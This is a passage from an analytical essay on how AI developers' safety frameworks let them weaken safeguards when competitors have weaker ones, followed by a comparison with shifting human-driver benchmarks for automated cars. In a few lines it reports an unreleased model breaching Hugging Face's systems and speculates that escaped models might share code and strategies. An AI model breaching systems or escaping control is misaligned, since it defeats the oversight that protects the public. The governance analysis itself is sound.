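A developer can make a model more dangerous by weakening its safeguards, even if the model gains no new ability. Several AI companies have reserved the right to do this when a competitor releases a comparable model with weaker protection. Their reasoning resembles the case for publishing another open-weight model, which is that if criminals can already get help elsewhere, strict safeguards on one more model may protect nobody. But this makes other companies' behaviour the baseline, so the least careful company can move it.

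Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found explicit or implied comparisons of this kind in at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks that developers had published by October 2025. The six belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Williams and colleagues call the practice unusual and find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The nearest parallel they offer is virus research, where one more laboratory handling a virus that many already study may add little risk. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike AI companies.

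### How Anthropic's emergency exception grew

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The policy's treatment of competitors has changed twice since then.

| Version | What a competitor would have to do | What Anthropic could then do | What else Anthropic promised |
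| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Scale up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent | Loosen its own restrictions | To consult government authorities first |
| October 2024 and May 2025 | Pass a capability threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so pose a serious risk to the world | Lower its required safeguards | To acknowledge the total risk from AI and press the US government to regulate |
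| 2026 | Nothing in particular | Continue without meeting its own recommendations for the industry | To keep at least its existing protections and publish its reasoning about risk |

The 2023 exception let Anthropic loosen its safeguards to defend against a "clearly bad actor", and only where AI could help to stop the catastrophe. By October 2024, Anthropic no longer needed to show that loosening them would make anyone safer. It could argue that its own models would add little risk because the competitor had already created most of the danger. It would also lobby the government afterwards instead of consulting it beforehand.

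Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The company ended that unconditional promise in February 2026 with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

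The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it plans to do itself widens as models become more capable. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that not even attackers backed by leading states could cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. Its own plan at that level includes ambitious security research and monitoring of all critical development work, but it says it can't guarantee the safety of AI that advanced.

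The new structure protects against one kind of drift, because Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against known biological and chemical weapons even if a competitor is careless.

### What Anthropic promises about competitors and reporting

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest version, has an appendix on competitors. Its main commitments concern "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. The appendix covers three situations:

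- Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will delay as needed until it reduces risk at least as much as they do.
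- A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

In the second and third situations, the comparison can only raise Anthropic's safeguards. But the appendix makes no commitment for the situation the company fears most, where it has close competitors and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, which leaves the decision to its judgement. It also concedes it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Since the first two commitments require clear or strong evidence, the company is free to continue when it is uncertain.

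Anthropic has stricter rules for explaining such a decision. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that analyses the absolute risk remaining after safeguards. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If the industry's total risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, the report must also cover:

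- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
- how much the comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits come from keeping its models available or developing better ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve it too.

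These rules address the problem with the fifteenth bus, whose file could omit the number of people it injured. A reader of the Risk Reports should be able to track the total risk as well as the latest difference. However, the policy doesn't set a level of total risk above which the comparison with competitors no longer justifies continuing, so the board and the trust could approve every report in a series while the total kept rising.

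### OpenAI's three conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had no provision on competitors in its first version, from 2023, but gained one in April 2025. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability, OpenAI's two levels of dangerous ability, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires for that type of risk, but only if:

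- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Under this provision, OpenAI must keep its safeguards unchanged if it can't confirm that the competitor's are weaker, so uncertainty favours caution. The provision nevertheless drew criticism when OpenAI announced it (Fortune, 2025).

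OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability, but a model may have reached that level first. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that another model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

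On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating under the existing framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. No finished version was publicly known by early December, so the 2025 provision on competitors apparently still applies.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document covering its legal duties in California and the European Union, contains no provision on competitors. One of its tiers for biological and chemical risk compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, so a competitor's new release can't raise that baseline. The company says that if a model's remaining risk is unacceptable, it will not deploy the model without further safeguards. A careless competitor may therefore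 give OpenAI a reason to relax its voluntary rules, but not its legal ones.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its decision to adopt its own safety measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but still allowed itself to relax security for a model no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. Meta's 2025 framework treats a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If either of two models could make the scenario possible, a literal reader could conclude that neither is critical.

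### Why holding back alone might make things worse

Anthropic's main reason for its 2026 rewrite is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off acting together but nobody gains by acting alone. If one developer pauses to improve safety while others carry on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also be unable to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the public would lose the benefits of its work. On this view, a company that cares only about safety might be right to keep developing.

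Suppose two companies are developing the same kind of system. If both hurry, each has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, for a total of about 4%. If both spend another year on safety, each has a 0.5% chance, for a total of about 1%. But if only one waits, the other takes the lead and no longer has a careful competitor whose safety methods it can copy. Its risk rises to 4%, which brings the total to about 4.5%, higher than if both had hurried.

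The conclusion depends on how much the careful company's pause changes its competitor's risk. If that risk rose only to 3%, the total would be about 3.5%, and pausing alone would be safer than hurrying. Pausing alone lowers total risk unless it raises the risk from other companies by more than it reduces the company's own. In this example, that reduction is 1.5 percentage points. Anthropic's policy does not estimate either amount. Anthropic calls the situation likely enough to prepare for, which is reasonable, but it has much to gain from concluding that it should continue.

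OpenAI justifies its own provision by arguing that a competitor's unprotected model raises the risk to the world and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. Google DeepMind likewise argues that some measures protect society only if every relevant organisation adopts them. A company that adopts such a measure alone does little good, and might buy more safety by spending the money elsewhere.

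These arguments are strongest for expensive measures. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its new monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and it described "great cost and delays" to its research. A company that accepted such expense and delay for years could fall behind competitors that did not. But the argument gives little reason to remove a filter that already works and costs little to run, so lowering existing safeguards needs a better justification than declining to pause.

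Williams and colleagues note that no framework openly cites competitive disadvantage as a reason, although it probably matters to companies. They also list commercial reasons to stay careful. A reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and companies that act early may have more influence over later regulation.

Lowering safeguards to match a rival's could also expose a company to legal liability. Suppose a worker has jobs at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would be enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have become ill anyway because of the other four. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. An AI company could be in an especially weak position if it had installed safeguards against a danger it recognised, then weakened them because a competitor had none. It would have difficulty claiming that nobody could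 have foreseen the harm.

OpenAI's pause shows that a leading company can sometimes hold back without waiting for its rivals. But the pause was partial and recent, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a company stopped for a year. Both companies would prefer common rules. Anthropic wants third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI now also argues that a lab holding back alone can lose ground, and it wants developers to prove their safeguards work before passing agreed limits.

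### What a company would have to know about its rival

Williams and colleagues examine three judgements a company has to make before lowering its safeguards. They add that the companies' frameworks don't explain how to make these judgements or deal with the difficulties.

The company must first establish that the competitor's model has crossed the relevant capability threshold. Developers struggle to do this even with their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had confirmed that the model needed them. Developers know far less about a competitor's model, and its published scores may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Companies have occasionally tested each other's models, which helps, but they can't count on a competitor's cooperation when the purpose is to justify weaker safeguards.

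The company then has to show that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. Some safeguards are secret for commercial or security reasons, and testing the finished model may not reveal measures taken before its release. Two companies can also get equally good protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies could compare safeguards reliably when they seem to lack rigorous ways to measure their own.

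Finally, the company must judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. To do this, it has to decide how large an increase is meaningful, which safeguards it can relax, and by how much.

If a company had an independent 80% chance of being right about each judgement, it would be right about all three only 51% of the time. Mistakes in the first two judgements, such as overestimating a competitor's model or underestimating its safeguards, also tend to make it easier to justify lowering one's own safeguards. A company that would save money by lowering its safeguards has a motive to make both mistakes.

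### When total risk stays the same

The third judgement depends on the type of harm, so even perfect information about the competitor would not settle it. The companies' argument for lowering safeguards is strongest for misuse. Suppose 1,000 criminals each ask an AI model for help with an attack. A careful company's model helps 1% of those who ask, and a competitor's equally capable model helps 20%. If all the criminals use the competitor's model, 200 get help. The careful company could lower its safeguards until its model helped 18%, and the total would still be 200.

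That result requires every criminal to know about the weaker model and to be able to switch to it easily. Williams and colleagues doubt both conditions. Criminals may use a well-known model because they have never heard of the less protected one, or they may lack the skill or hardware to run an open model. If only 600 of the 1,000 criminals use the competitor's model, it helps 120 of them, and the careful company's model helps 4 of the other 400. After the careful company lowers its safeguards, its model helps 72 of those 400. The total rises from 124 to 192, even though the company's safeguards are still stronger than its competitor's.

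A third condition is that using both models together must give criminals no extra advantage. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold. As in the two-stage attack described earlier, one model may be good at a step that the other does badly. The company would then have weakened the protection around an ability that criminals could not get from the competitor.

The possibility that users will switch to a competitor's model is irrelevant to accidents, because the victims are not looking for the most dangerous model. Say the careful company has 50 million users, and its model's bad medical advice seriously harms one user in a million each year. If the company relaxes its safeguards until the rate matches a competitor's five in a million, the number of its users harmed rises from 50 to 250 a year, and the competitor's users are no safer. Other harms of this kind include worsening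 a user's mental illness and helping someone to commit suicide.

The companies' argument applies even less well to loss of control. As with the ten independent systems described earlier, one poorly controlled model doesn't reduce the danger from another. A company that relaxed its controls because a competitor had done so would add a second source of danger, and Williams and colleagues note that escaped models might even exchange code and strategies.

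The argument for matching a rival's weaker safeguards is most convincing for those that protect a model's weights from theft. A thief gains little by stealing weights if anyone can already download an equally capable model that is just as easy to use and adapt. Williams and colleagues think the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets a company compare its model with open models when deciding how much security it needs. They find it less clear whether the code permits the same reasoning for other safeguards.

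### Sudden drops and slow slides

Safeguards could weaken across the industry through a race to the bottom, in which one company abandons a safety norm and several others quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. Suppose five careful companies each let through 1% of dangerous requests, and a sixth releases a comparable model that lets through 20%. If all five have policies that allow them to lower their safeguards when a competitor's are weaker, they could all do so within months. They might follow even if each would have preferred everyone to stay at 1%.

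The slower process is closer to baseline creep in the strict sense, because each company's small change raises the baseline for the next company's decision. Suppose six companies each add 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a disaster. After five years, that chance has risen by about three percentage points, although no single decision added more than 0.1.

A sudden drop in safeguards is easier to notice than a slow slide. If five companies weakened their safeguards at once, customers, journalists and governments might react, especially if the companies had promised to announce such changes. A slow slide may attract little attention until a serious incident, unless a regulator or another body is tracking the cumulative change. Public acknowledgement of each change, as OpenAI promises, would help expose a sudden drop, but someone would have to add up the announcements to detect a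 slow slide.

Safeguards can also drift without reference to competitors. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the threats covered by that standard did not justify this protection. Other recent revisions to its policy include both tighter and looser rules. The company publishes a log of the changes from each version to the next, but seeing how far the policy has moved since 2023 requires comparing the first version with the latest.

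### Whether staying ahead of the rival stops the slide

OpenAI's third condition, that its safeguards must stay more protective than the competitor's, is the main barrier to a race to the bottom. If measurements are accurate, it limits how far safeguards can fall but doesn't stop them from falling. Suppose the five careful companies all promise to let through at least a tenth less than the careless one. Because the careless company lets through 20%, they can go from 1% to 18% but no further. If every company in the industry had made the same promise, the least protective one could not lower its safeguards at all, because it would have no weaker competitor to cite.

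The promise therefore limits the damage, but the limit depends on a company that has promised nothing. If the careless company's next model lets through 40% of dangerous requests, the others may move to 36%. If it later improves to 10%, they must tighten to 9% to stay ahead, but the promise does not require them to return to 1%. Letting through 18% is also riskier for a highly capable model than for a weak one, so the risk can grow even if the percentages stay the same.

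Measurement errors weaken the promise further. Suppose the five companies decide one after another, each comparing itself with the least protective competitor at the time. Each overestimates that competitor's failure rate by a quarter, perhaps because it can't see all of the competitor's safeguards, and then sets its own rate a tenth below the estimate.

| Company | Weakest competitor's true rate | Estimated rate | Company's new rate |
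| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 20.0% | 25.0% | 22.5% |
| Second | 22.5% | 28.1% | 25.3% |
| Third | 25.3% | 31.6% | 28.5% |
| Fourth | 28.5% | 35.6% | 32.0% |
| Fifth | 32.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% |

Every company believes that it is more protective than its competitor, and every one is wrong. If e is the overestimate and g is the promised gap, each step multiplies the failure rate by

(1 + e) × (1 − g)

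With a measurement error e of 25% and a gap g of 10%, the rate grows by 12.5% per step. It stops growing only if the gap is at least 20%, which is enough to cancel the error. OpenAI does not say how much more protective than the competitor it must be, so a gap too small to cancel its measurement error would satisfy the wording. Its promise to share supporting information could help outsiders catch such errors if the competitor also disclosed enough to check them.

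The condition on overall risk could stop the slide earlier if the company compared the risk after the change with the risk before any company had lowered its safeguards. OpenAI's wording does not require that comparison. If each company uses the current level of risk as its baseline, the fifth can argue that dangerous help is already easy to get from the other five. On balance, the promise to stay ahead slows the slide but does not reliably stop it. A minimum level that no competitor can change, such as Anthropic's commitment to keep at least its existing protections, would be more dependable.

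### Whether any company has used these provisions

Williams and colleagues' analysis and the company documents discussed here record no case of a company lowering its safeguards under one of these provisions. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". OpenAI would have to announce any such adjustment, and its recent announcements describe stricter safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (November 2026) reported that the company now monitored its models across most internal and external uses.

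Competitors may have had influence even though there is no recorded case. Anthropic had promised to keep risk acceptable regardless of what others did. It rewrote that promise in anticipation of competitors' behaviour, without needing to use its 2025 exception.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using its special provision. Under the framework, its Safety Advisory Group is supposed to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether a dangerous model has adequate safeguards. This includes public evidence of how well other companies protect comparable models. That part of the framework does not repeat the three conditions, so a competitor's weak safeguards could help a model get approved without OpenAI having to announce that it had adjusted its requirements.

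## Automated cars and the changing human driver

Makers of automated cars usually compare them with human drivers, whose crash rate changes without anyone approving the change. It changes as people look at their phones, drink more or less, move to busier roads, and buy cars that brake by themselves. "Safer than a human driver" is therefore a different standard in each year and place. A car company that uses this standard, like an AI company that compares its safeguards with a rival's, depends on the behavior of people who have made no commitment to it.

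Baseline creep in the strict sense can happen only when one automated system is the baseline for the next, which French rules already allow.

### How researchers build a human benchmark

A human benchmark is an estimate of how often people crash per mile in conditions like those an automated car faces. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) describe how to build one in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*. They have an interest in the result because they work for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. But they used only public data, so others can repeat the calculation.

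Researchers can get data on human drivers' crashes from insurance claims, from studies that put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars, or from police records. Scanlon and colleagues chose police records because they are public and cover far more driving. But by one national estimate, people don't report 32% of crashes that cause injuries and 60% of those that only damage property to the police. Companies with automated cars, by contrast, have had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator.

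To correct for unreported crashes, researchers divide the police figure by the share of crashes that people report. For injuries, they divide by 0.68, which raises the human rate by 47%. For property damage, the estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported multiplies the human rate by 2.5, but another study's estimate of 84% would multiply it by 6.25. Choosing the higher estimate instead of the lower one therefore makes the human rate of property-damage crashes appear two and a half times as high.

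Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100. Operators of automated fleets count their own crashed vehicles, so the human figure must count vehicles too. Waymo illustrates the difference with national data for 2022, when police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An automated car exactly as safe as the average driver would look more than 70% worse if it were compared with the first figure.

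Researchers then match the places, roads and vehicles in the human crash data to those of the automated cars. Scanlon and colleagues used the counties containing Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, left out freeways because driverless taxis did not yet carry passengers on them, and counted only passenger vehicles. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues later added freeways in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (2025) and found that drivers in Atlanta had nearly 3.5 times as many injury crashes per freeway mile as drivers in Phoenix. Nationally, the death rate per mile in 2023 was 2.7 times as high on ordinary streets as on freeways.

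These benchmarks do not separate vehicles by age. A mile driven in a 2005 car counts the same as a mile driven in last year's model, although only the newer car is likely to brake automatically.

### How a 43% advantage became 10%

Tesla's safety reports compared crash rates without the matching. They gave one rate for Teslas using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, and another for Teslas using only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. From mid-2018 to early 2021, the rate with Autopilot was 43% lower on average.

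Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, calculated how much of this gap came from differences in the types of road driven. An earlier study found that drivers covered 93% of their Autopilot distance, but 30% of their other distance, on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour. Goodall treated these roads as freeways. In a separate national study, drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads as on freeways.

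In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's figures implied 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot. If f is the rate on freeways, then

0.93 × f + 0.07 × 2.01 × f = 23.9

which gives an f of about 22.3. If drivers had used Autopilot on the same mix of roads as the national sample, with 28% of the distance on freeways, the rate would have been

0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 2.01 × 22.3

or roughly 38.6. The same adjustment barely changes the rate without Autopilot, from 48.8 to 49.5. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter therefore shrinks from 51% to 22%. Over all eleven quarters, the average advantage shrinks from 43% to 10%, and in two of them Autopilot had the higher adjusted rate.

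The 10% figure is rough because the road data came from only 28 cars, mostly around Boston, and Goodall had to assume that Tesla drivers also crash twice as often off freeways. Other differences remained, such as drivers often switching Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, when crashes are more likely. Tesla later revised its published crash rates, which Goodall discusses in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023).

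Even a perfect estimate would not have shown that Autopilot was safer than an ordinary driver, because the comparison group was also driving Teslas with active safety features. Goodall could not compare Autopilot directly with the general public because Tesla had not defined a crash clearly enough. Such a comparison would also have to adjust for age, since Tesla owners are concentrated between 50 and 70. This adjustment raised the estimated crash rates by about 11%.

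### What recent comparisons found

The best independent evidence on driverless cars comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 977 incidents involving automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, so they did not have to guess how many crashes people fail to report. After excluding incidents such as those on private property, they judged that only 22% might have met that standard.

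From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but the sample there was small.

Waymo's own figures cover 271 million miles through June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than its human benchmark, and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. Teoh and colleagues found a similar 81% reduction in injury crashes, which makes the overall conclusion more credible.

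The two human benchmarks behind these similar results are far apart. For ordinary streets in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put human drivers at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo puts them at 6.71. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues average over the wider urban area. The two studies also count Waymo's own crashes differently, at 0.31 per million miles in Teoh and colleagues' study and 0.67 in Waymo's. Each study uses roughly matching methods for Waymo and human drivers, and Waymo's crash rate is 76% lower in the first and 90% lower in the second. Comparing Waymo's 0.67 with Teoh and colleagues' benchmark of 1.27 would give a reduction of only 47%, so it is unsafe to use one study's benchmark in another.

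Injury figures need another adjustment because a driverless car can travel with nobody inside. Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that 28% of sufficiently serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Having nobody in the car to hurt is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the car drives better.

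The IIHS data provide little evidence about deaths. Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none.

### The benchmark has already moved

Teoh and colleagues also give human crash rates for each year, which show how much the baseline can change in a short time. The table shows police-reported crashes per million miles. For Waymo, it includes crashes that might reasonably have been reported to the police.

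| City | Human drivers, 2022 | Human drivers, 2023 | Human drivers, 2024 | Waymo, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 4.21 | 4.56 | 5.55 | 0.96 |
| San Francisco | 2.55 | 2.72 | 2.03 | 1.41 |

In Phoenix, the human rate rose by about a third from 2022 to 2024. Waymo's 2024 rate was 77% lower than the 2022 human rate and 83% lower than the 2024 human rate. In San Francisco, the human rate fell by a quarter from 2023 to 2024. Waymo's 2024 rate there was 48% lower than the 2023 human rate but only 31% lower than the 2024 human rate.

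Record-keeping may account for part of such a change, since some Californian police forces pass on only some of their property-damage reports. But injury crashes, which they must pass on, also fell by 22% in San Francisco in 2024, and injury crashes in Phoenix rose by a third from 2022.

Official data take time to appear, so even a benchmark described as current may be out of date. The IIHS study was published in July 2026, but its data ended in 2024. Waymo (2026) said in June that its comparison covered human drivers "over the same period", but according to its methodology page, the benchmarks come from a study by Scanlon and colleagues, which used 2022 data, and from an extension published in 2025. It is unclear how recent the human figures are. If they are older than the automated ones, the comparison depends on the constancy assumption used in drug trials, that the old comparator still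 performs as it once did.

### When assistance makes human drivers safer

Driver assistance features steadily push human crash rates down. Goodall (2024), in *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates*, collects estimates of how many US vehicles had each feature in 2022 and how well the features work.

| Feature | Share of US vehicles, 2022 | Measured effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
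| Warning of a crash ahead | 28% | 16% fewer crashes into the vehicle in front |
| Automatic emergency braking | 22% | 45% fewer crashes into the vehicle in front |
| Warning of leaving the lane | 24% | 3% fewer lane-departure crashes |
| Steering back into the lane | About 15% | 30% fewer lane-departure crashes |

Drivers don't always use the safety features their cars have. When researchers checked cars at dealerships around Washington, 93% of those with automatic braking had it switched on, but only 8% of those with lane-departure prevention did. Most features spread by two to four percentage points a year. At that pace, automatic braking would have gone from 22% of vehicles in 2022 to between 30% and 38% in 2026.

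A benchmark from before these features spread will make automated cars look better than they would beside today's cars. The size of the error depends on how many crashes the features can prevent. In the IIHS data, rear-end crashes made up 1.27 of the 4.06 human crashes per million miles. If automatic braking prevented 45% of these and spread from 22% of vehicles to all vehicles, the total human rate would fall by about 12%, to 3.57.

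Against that lower rate, Waymo's 1.28 would be 64% lower instead of 68%. But Waymo would benefit too, because other cars would run into its taxis less often. If two-vehicle crashes in which someone hit a Waymo from behind fell in the same proportion, Waymo's own rate would drop to about 1.18 and its advantage would be 67%, almost unchanged. Better human-driven cars are therefore much more likely to erase a small advantage than a large one.

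### When human driving gets worse

US roads became more dangerous around 2020. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the death rate was 1.13 per 100 million miles in 2018, 1.36 in 2021 and about 1.34 in 2022. It has since started to fall. Scanlon and colleagues cite an early estimate of 39,345 deaths in 2024, which would be a rate of about 1.23 if Americans drove as far as they did in 2022. They note that the rate has hardly changed overall since 2013, even though cars have gained many safety features.

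An automated car that causes 1.30 deaths per 100 million miles would have failed a comparison with human drivers in 2018, passed in 2021 and 2022, and failed again in 2024, without any change to the car. A company that applied for approval in 2021 or 2022 could have put it on the road for years.

Assistance can make people worse drivers if they stop paying attention. Suppose a set of features prevents 30% of the crashes that would otherwise happen, but drivers who rely on them get into 20% more dangerous situations. The crash rate then falls by 16% instead of 30%, since 0.7 × 1.2 is 0.84. If dangerous situations rose by more than 43%, the features would increase crashes overall. Measurements of real crashes, such as the 45% figure for automatic braking, already include the effect of any such carelessness at the time of the study. They can't show whether people who have used assistance for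 many years will lose the skill to drive without it.

When the human crash rate changes, researchers struggle to tell how much of the change comes from the cars and how much from the people driving them, because US registration databases don't list assistance features and police rarely note them. In Texas, where crash reports have a field for automation, officers recorded any automation in only 0.23% of vehicles that crashed between March 2023 and July 2024, far below the share that had it.

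### One automated car, four comparisons

Suppose an automated car has 3.0 crashes per million miles, and human drivers in cars without assistance have 4.0. New cars come with features that together prevent 30% of crashes, and a quarter of the cars now on the road have them. The fourth row adds a 10% increase in every human driver's crash rate from more distracted driving.

| Comparison group | Human crashes per million miles | The automated car's rate |
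| --- | --- | --- |
| Old fleet without assistance | 4.0 | 25% lower |
| Current fleet, a quarter with assistance | 3.7 | 19% lower |
| New cars with assistance | 2.8 | 7% higher |
| Current fleet after distraction increases | 4.07 | 26% lower |

The company could truthfully advertise a 25% improvement based on old data, even though a family that traded a new car for the automated one would be slightly more likely to crash. The increase in distraction cancels the average improvement from driver assistance so far, so the automated car again looks about as good as it did compared with the old fleet.

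If the automated car had only 1.0 crash per million miles, its crash rate would be 75%, 73% and 64% lower than those of the first three groups. The choice of baseline would then affect how large an improvement could be advertised, but it would not change the decision.

### Which driver should count

Waymo compares its cars with the average of all human drivers in the areas it serves, to learn how the cars change the existing situation. Researchers have long judged seat belts, airbags and stability control this way. The average is also practical to calculate because police records and public mileage estimates already cover all drivers. A city deciding whether driverless taxis have reduced crashes needs this comparison, provided the taxis replace typical driving.

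The average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, asleep or reading messages. Teoh and colleagues therefore caution that a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't make a fleet safe, and they distinguish how people actually drive from how well they could. Streetsblog USA's (2026) headline about their study more bluntly called the human standard "way too low." On this view, a company's cars should have to match a careful and competent driver, because being safer than a group that includes drunk drivers wouldn't be enough to qualify a person for a license.

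This standard is also more stable. More drunk driving would raise the average crash rate but would not change how well a sober person can drive. The standard is hard to measure, though, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and alert. Goodall defined a "model" driver as sober, rested, attentive and cautious, and estimated that such people crash at two-thirds the average rate. Applying that fraction to the IIHS data would lower the human benchmark from 4.06 to about 2.7, and Waymo's rate would still be 53% below it. Waymo also compares its cars with a simulated driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger, but it has no mileage data for calculating such a driver's crash rate.

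Others compare driverless cars with what people would otherwise have ridden in. Supporters of marginal risk make the same counterfactual argument for AI models. By that argument, if someone takes a driverless taxi instead of a new car with automatic braking, the taxi should be compared with that car. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re have used insurance claims to compare driverless taxis with the latest generation of human-driven cars. For passengers who would have taken an ordinary taxi, the best comparison might be professional drivers. Several researchers have tried this in California, but the companies did not report crash severity consistently enough for a close match.

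A benchmark frozen at one date would stop worse driving from lowering the standard. If regulators had kept the 2018 death rate as the benchmark, the car with 1.30 deaths per 100 million miles could not have passed in 2021. But as driver assistance spreads, a frozen benchmark becomes too easy to meet. By 2035, an automated car could be safer than the drivers of 2018 and still be more dangerous than almost any new car on sale.

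A regulator can avoid both problems by using the lower of the current human rate and the lowest reliable rate from earlier years. This applies the best-so-far baseline to human drivers. Regulators would need to average over several years, so that one lucky year did not set the standard permanently, and adjust for changes in where people drive. This rule is better than the current average alone for approving a new system, because a company should not get a licence just because human driving has become worse. The current average for similar trips is still the right comparison when measuring whether a fleet has prevented crashes.

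### Whether a higher bar costs lives

A stricter baseline can keep a useful system off the road. The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state safety officials, raised this concern when it welcomed the IIHS study. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, chief executive Jonathan Adkins says people have expected automated vehicles "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" of tens of thousands of deaths.

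Delaying automated cars until they are much safer than human drivers can lead to many deaths. Suppose automated cars could take over a tenth of US driving, with a death rate 20% below the human average. If that driving accounts for a tenth of the 39,345 road deaths in 2024, the cars would prevent about 790 deaths a year. If a regulator insisted on a rate 50% below average and had to wait three years for a car that good, about 2,360 more people would die during the wait.

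But the better cars would then prevent about 1,970 deaths a year. Over ten years, including the three-year wait, they would prevent almost 13,800 deaths, compared with 7,900 if the first cars went into service at once and never improved. If the first cars would have improved just as fast after approval, waiting saves nobody and only adds the 2,360 deaths. So the argument for waiting depends on whether developers keep improving cars that have already been approved. A regulator could get most of the benefit of both policies by approving the first cars for a limited period and renewing the approval only if they meet the higher standard by a set date.

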